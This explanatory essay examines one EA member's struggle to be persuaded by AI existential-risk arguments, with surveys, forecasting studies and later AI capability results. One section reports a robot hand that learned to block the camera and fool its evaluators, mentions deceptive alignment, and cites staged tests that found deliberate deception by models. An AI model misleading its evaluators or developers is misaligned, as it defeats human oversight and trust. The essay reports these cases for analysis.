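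Other writers have made similar points. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that discussions of existential risk should include systems less powerful than AGI, even those that already exist. AI Impacts describes how AI could make cataclysmic accidents more likely and intensify competition until it leads to an outcome none of the competitors wanted. The philosophers Cappelen and Goldstein, in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the case for AI risk to two premises: AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Neither premise mentions general intelligence, so Hyvärinen's doubts about AGI would count against this version only if narrow systems could not become extremely powerful.

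Hyvärinen thought the field's focus was too narrow and wanted someone to write down the limits of what AI short of superintelligence could do. Colin supported the idea because knowing those limits would show which dangers people could stop worrying about.

The commenter who had raised intractability agreed that misuse needed more attention, but pointed out that safety researchers already took it seriously. The evidence was *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke and colleagues, 2021), which was sent in August 2020 to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations and elsewhere, 75 of whom answered. According to the course page the commenter quoted, the researchers' average guess was a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI that seeks influence. The page listed other kinds of catastrophe separately.

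The survey records what one group thought in 2020 and is weak evidence about the risk itself. Most respondents worked for organisations that study these dangers, so they were more likely than other experts to think them serious. The scenarios also overlapped. Jonas Schuett, who co-wrote the survey, acknowledged this limitation and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". One critic complained that a single question combined the dangers of using AI too much and using it too little. The reply on the survey's discussion page was that combining them seemed reasonable, because different decisions about AI could have prevented the catastrophe in both cases, but that the instructions should have made this clear.

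### Her expectations and the AI of 2026

Hyvärinen's doubts about AGI were partly predictions about technology, and some of those predictions looked wrong by late 2026. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that on 6 October OpenAI had released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error.

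AI systems could also do much longer tasks by then. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on its newer and harder tasks, compared with about an hour on earlier tasks in March 2025. Anthropic (November 2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index*.

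The mathematics results show that Hyvärinen's expectation about science was wrong, at least for mathematics, since a trained model produced new research on hundreds of problems. They do not settle whether deep learning alone can lead to AGI. Developers now train models on text and then have them practise tasks and learn from their scores, which resembles the combination of methods the commenter suggested to her. Hyvärinen never specified how much a developer could add to deep learning before it no longer counted as deep learning alone, so both sides could claim to have been right.

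Her argument about data also still partly holds. Developers can create practice material in mathematics and software without having to collect it, because a computer can check a proof or run a program, but this is harder to do for a doctor's sense of touch. Claude Fable 5.2 also fell short of the professional standard on more than half of the freelance projects. But METR found that models were improving even on tasks that are hard to score.

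Her 1% chance of AGI is much harder to defend, because it was supposed to cover a hundred years and AI came this far in less than five. None of these results show that an AGI would be dangerous, so they don't change her 80%. But her other two figures were so high that even a modest increase in the 1% would matter. A 10% chance of AGI would bring her total to about 8%.

Hyvärinen does not seem to have published a revised estimate. Her later comments, collected on the Forum in *All of Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen's Comments + Replies*, are mostly about other subjects, such as local EA groups, writing style and student life in Finland. In one undated comment, apparently written after the exchange with Barten, she said she had looked in various places and still had "no idea" what the best current forecasts were for AI or for the chance that it ends in disaster.

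## Why the same explanations persuaded some readers and not her

Hyvärinen finished Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2021 and told a small EA group chat that she now took AI risk much less seriously. Parts of the book had struck her as too weird. In one, Bostrom considers whether programmers who failed to specify human values might have their AI adopt the values of alien-built superintelligences, since these could be closer to human values than a random AI's would be. Hyvärinen first thought he meant ordinary aliens, then discovered that he meant aliens elsewhere in a multiverse. By her account in *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, Bostrom suggested simulating all of physics to approximate what such AIs would value and called this less ideal but "more easily implementable", though it did not sound very implementable to her.

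Caleb, who had accepted the book's arguments almost at once, doubted that Hyvärinen had understood the passage. He thought Bostrom meant reasoning through counterfactuals, not running an actual simulation, though he agreed that the passage was weird and abstract. Either way, the passage is about a possible remedy, and the case for AI risk does not depend on it. But readers can't check everything in such a book, so they have to trust the writer's judgment on some of it. Hyvärinen wrote that material like this made it hard to take even the more sensible parts seriously.

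She thought Bostrom explained well why the first solutions people think of are hard to carry out, but he used variables in his formulas without defining them. A sentence on MIRI's website convinced her more than the whole book. In it, MIRI asked readers to consider that the future of civilisation might depend on people writing code that works the first time they deploy it, which programmers seldom manage.

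Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which she read next, seemed far more credible. Russell discussed systems already in use, such as recommendation engines, and pointed out that a strong AI on the internet could easily manipulate people who spend so much time at their computers. He gave no enormous numbers, and his AGI was not godlike. She came away thinking that researchers could approach AI safety in a meaningful way, but that it was still many advances away from any method she knew. A friend outside EA, an algorithms researcher, read both books and found Bostrom's a bit nuts and Russell clearly sane. He could not tell why Russell worried about AI when the local ML professor did not, and decided to stay out of it.

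Shorter and more technical writing did not help much either. In 2019, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" seemed to her to list ordinary good practice, such as choosing suitable reward functions, and she assumed that industry would solve all of it for its own reasons. She liked Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*, part of the AGISF course, but she would have been reluctant to discuss it with her colleagues and wanted something closer to current technology.

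Ngo, who had designed the course out of frustration at how badly people in the field explained it to ML practitioners, found neither book very persuasive. In Ngo's view, *Superintelligence* explains orthogonality and instrumental convergence reasonably well but says too little about machine learning to support such large claims. *Human Compatible* rebuts some bad objections, but Russell spends only a couple of pages on the core of the alignment problem and does not connect ordinary ML to superintelligence. Ngo's best guess was that Hyvärinen remained unconvinced largely because she held the arguments to an unusually high standard. Another commenter found this plausible, having noticed the same high standards in other people who had thought hard about AI risk and remained unconvinced. The explanation may be true, but it is generous, and nobody in the thread had a way to test it.

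Ngo also thought that Russell oversold his remedy, assistance games. In an assistance game, the AI tries to help people without knowing at first what they prefer, and learns their preferences by observing them. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, suggested that Ngo and Russell disagreed mainly because Ngo expected ML to lead to AGI and Russell did not. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought that almost all of the problem lay in how the AI should revise its beliefs about what people value, and that the approach left this part unsolved. Shah answered that the rocket equation also left most of the work of reaching the Moon undone, and was still a good reason for excitement. Ngo replied that assistance games accounted for less than 5% of the conceptual work of alignment, and probably less than 1%, whether or not AGI came from ML. Shah thought there was about a 50% chance that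 one known objection would defeat the approach, but he would still have pursued it if that were the only objection. All three took the danger of AI seriously, so their dispute over the remedy is not evidence against the danger. But a newcomer who found Russell's book the most credible could not have learned from it how little some of his allies thought of his solution.

### Who found the books convincing

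Hyvärinen's friends had sent her many texts that were meaningful to them, but it took her "way too long" to think of asking what they had read before they were convinced. They usually answered that they had always known AI was important and had started reading for that reason. A commenter who had learned about AI safety from online videos suggested that her friends were unusual, and perhaps clever enough to have worked out the arguments themselves. Hyvärinen replied that they had not worked them out, but had already thought AI could change a great deal and got on board quickly when they heard that people were working on making it go well.

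She then looked for people more like herself. When she signed up for AGISF, she had asked for a group with at least one person from industry, but she did not get one, and few of the participants who introduced themselves had an industry background. Through the course's chat she found three people who had worked in or studied ML before they took an interest in AI safety. They had first heard of it from sources such as 80,000 Hours and LessWrong, and all three said *Superintelligence* had deeply influenced them.

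This surprised Hyvärinen, who wondered if the book was a good introduction after all. The answers show that it can convince a reader with technical training. But she was asking people who had later taken a course in AI safety. Anyone who had read the book and lost interest, as her algorithms friend did, would probably not have been in the chat, so three answers from that group don't show how often the book convinces its readers.

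### Intuitions and missing steps

Hyvärinen suspected that she and the enthusiasts had different intuitions, but she could only list explanations for this that she thought were wrong. She did not think she lacked empathy for machines, because she apologised to her Python scripts and had to keep reminding herself that GPT-3 could not lie on purpose, since it did not know what was true. She did not think the difference was mathematical ability either, because she could name 15 people who were better at mathematics than she was, and only one of them was interested in AI safety.

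Caleb proposed that people begin with different priors, meaning how likely they find something before they consider the specific arguments. He knew that current systems did dumb things all the time, but this weighed less with him than the idea that AI could in principle become much smarter than people. He could not give a conclusive reason why. He wondered whether he believed in the power of intelligence because he had spent much of his childhood trying to prove that he was smart. Hyvärinen had wondered the same about herself, so that experience cannot explain the difference between them.

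The commenter rachelAF, who had an academic background in ML and whose team worked on AGI safety, thought the argument was hard to understand because no definitive version existed. She saw only "a collection of fuzzy arguments and intuitions", which convinced the many people who already shared the intuitions. She encouraged Hyvärinen to write down concrete objections and recommended the book *The Alignment Problem*, which has more about modern ML.

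If rachelAF was right, the community could have trouble seeing the gaps in its own explanations. Writers leave out steps that seem obvious to them. Readers with the same intuitions fill in the missing step without noticing, while readers with different intuitions get stuck or feel that something is off, and leave. Those who stay write the next explanations and leave out the same step, because nobody around them has asked about it. One commenter worried that EA was selecting people in this way. The commenter knew people who badly wanted to do good but had left over a disagreement with some common EA belief, and thought this would make the movement worse at checking its biases. This selection could happen whether or not AI risk is real, but it makes agreement within the community weaker evidence that the risk is real.

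Other steps may be missing because people only say them aloud. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts in the field, reports that many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI labs and shared offices. Hyvärinen was in Finland and had no access to those conversations.

### What it means for an AI to "deceive"

Hyvärinen's complaint about the word "deceive" led to a change in the course. The AGISF reading guide cited 2017 work in which Paul Christiano and colleagues trained systems on human feedback. People watched short clips of a system's behaviour and picked the better one, and the system learned to do what they preferred. In one case, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping, and the evaluators rewarded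 it. The guide described this kind of result as an agent learning to deceive the human evaluator.

Hyvärinen thought humans were simply bad at labelling images. She objected to calling this deception because safety researchers also discuss "deceptive alignment", in which a system misleads its developers on purpose, and a newcomer could easily confuse the two. She allowed that the choice of word was partly a matter of taste, but she suspected it also reflected a real difference in thinking, since someone who sees today's systems as agents may feel that they are playing tricks.

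Ngo thanked her and rewrote the passage to say that Christiano's agent learned behaviour that "misled the human evaluator". The new version described a second example, which the guide had also called deception, as behaviour that a reward model (a program trained to predict human ratings) had misclassified. Ngo added that deliberate deception was probably beyond the agents of the time. Ngo planned to make this distinction clearer in later teaching material and to drop the term "mesa-optimiser", which had come up in the confusing conversation that made Hyvärinen start writing.

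Her description of the problem as poor labelling fits the robot hand. Training reinforced the movements that earned approval, without the hand needing to represent what the evaluators believed. But the description can make the problem sound easier than it is. A second camera would have shown the evaluators what the hand was really doing. When work is too difficult for people to judge, though, nobody may be able to label it reliably, and training could keep rewarding whatever looks right.

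Ngo's remark about the limits of current agents is now out of date. Later tests of advanced models, such as those the evaluation organisation Apollo Research published in 2024, found deliberate deception in staged situations. Because the testers designed these situations so that deception would help a model reach its goal, the results are evidence of what models can do, not of how often they would do it in ordinary use.

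### Links and plain language

Hyvärinen disliked it when people answered her questions with a link, because the text rarely addressed what confused her. If she said she had already read it, they might give up and tell her it was fine to have different views. She would have preferred to hear why they thought it answered her question. She guessed that some people sent links to save time and others because they were afraid of saying something wrong. People also left out their technical assumptions, such as how accurate a system would have to be or where its data would come from. She often felt that they were only estimating whether she was worth persuading, though she thought this was probably unfair to most of them.

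The commenter technicalities, who had needed about three years to understand the argument, apologised for being another frustrating person with a link and sent Hyvärinen a post they had written, which argued from empirical examples instead of grand claims about intelligence. Hyvärinen was mostly unmoved. She liked the minimal style, but she had seen most of the examples before and found some sentences off-putting. She also did not know whether she was supposed to comment on particular parts or describe how the post had affected her. The commenter asked her to say what was wrong with it, and both were willing to talk by phone.

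Another commenter tried to restate the case without jargon. People will build more powerful AI because they want it to do important and difficult things, and the more it can do, the more it will affect the world. Training an AI means searching through possible programs for one whose outputs pass some test. It is easy to test whether a program has labelled a picture of an animal correctly, but much harder to test whether a drug it has designed will cure a disease. People also can't test every input. The commenter compared this to checking an approximation of a very wobbly curve at a limited number of points. The approximation could be badly wrong between those points. If the AI is powerful enough, one bad output could do great damage.

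This version suits a reader like Hyvärinen because it starts from ordinary ML and never mentions what an AI "wants". It also establishes less, because a bad output could cause a disaster, but the argument still needs something like a system that pursues goals and resists correction to explain a permanent loss of control. The commenter estimated about a 10% chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe within a century and had considerable doubt that AI safety was the most important problem.

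Hyvärinen had been scared to publish the essay because she thought people might be angry that she disliked *Superintelligence*, or decide that she had not understood the subject. Instead, the designer of the course agreed with her about the book, and several readers wrote that they were struggling in the same way. Later EA Forum posts linked to hers, including "A Keynesian/Hayekian model of community building" (May 2022) and "Reasons for my negative feelings towards the AI risk discussion" (September 2022).

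### Studies of other readers

Other ML specialists besides Hyvärinen also disliked material that people in EA admired. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked roughly 28 randomly selected authors from major ML conferences to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical pieces by ML researchers, and rated a series by the ML researcher Jacob Steinhardt highest. The three lowest-rated pieces were popular in EA, and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last. In their comments, the researchers often asked for empirical evidence and complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

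This was a small pilot study, and the exact ranking is uncertain. Everyone got the readings in the same order, which could have affected the scores. One commenter calculated that the difference in liking between the top two pieces could easily be due to chance. Another noticed that the best-liked pieces tended to be less insistent about existential risk, while the two least-liked were the most direct. So the participating researchers may have preferred some pieces because they made weaker claims. Gates and Burns did not measure whether anyone's view of the risk changed.

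*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether short texts changed readers' views on AI. The survey had 111 respondents, mostly academics, and about 10% of the people invited by email took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read one of four randomly assigned short texts, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents rated an essay by Russell most favourably, but none of the texts changed their views by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people got past this stage, and they spent a few minutes reading, so the survey could have missed a small effect and could not show what a whole book or course might do.

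Only 21% of the respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the research. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and the causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Hyvärinen's friends said they had worried first and read about it later. Hyvärinen had learned the concepts and remained unconvinced.

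Her doubt that deep learning alone would lead to AGI was common in her profession. Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing ML methods could produce AGI, which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. On a five-point scale of agreement, safety researchers averaged 3.57 and people in industry 2.29. The survey included only about ten safety researchers and eighteen people from industry, and respondents who had seen the results of 2026 might answer differently. Still, if so many practitioners doubted this step, an introduction that assumed it would have stopped persuading many of them at that point.

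More time and better discussion may not resolve this kind of disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute project in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records, read, debated and looked for cruxes for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical worried participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard.

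These sceptics did not share Hyvärinen's main doubt. They and the worried participants both put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%, so they must have disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. They said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more. The worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven others extinct.

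Hyvärinen had hoped that understanding how the enthusiasts thought would at least show her where she disagreed with them. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that its two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so understanding the other side is evidently not enough to produce agreement. But one reader of the results noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's position left out the claim that group had put first in its own summary, which was that humanity's survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.
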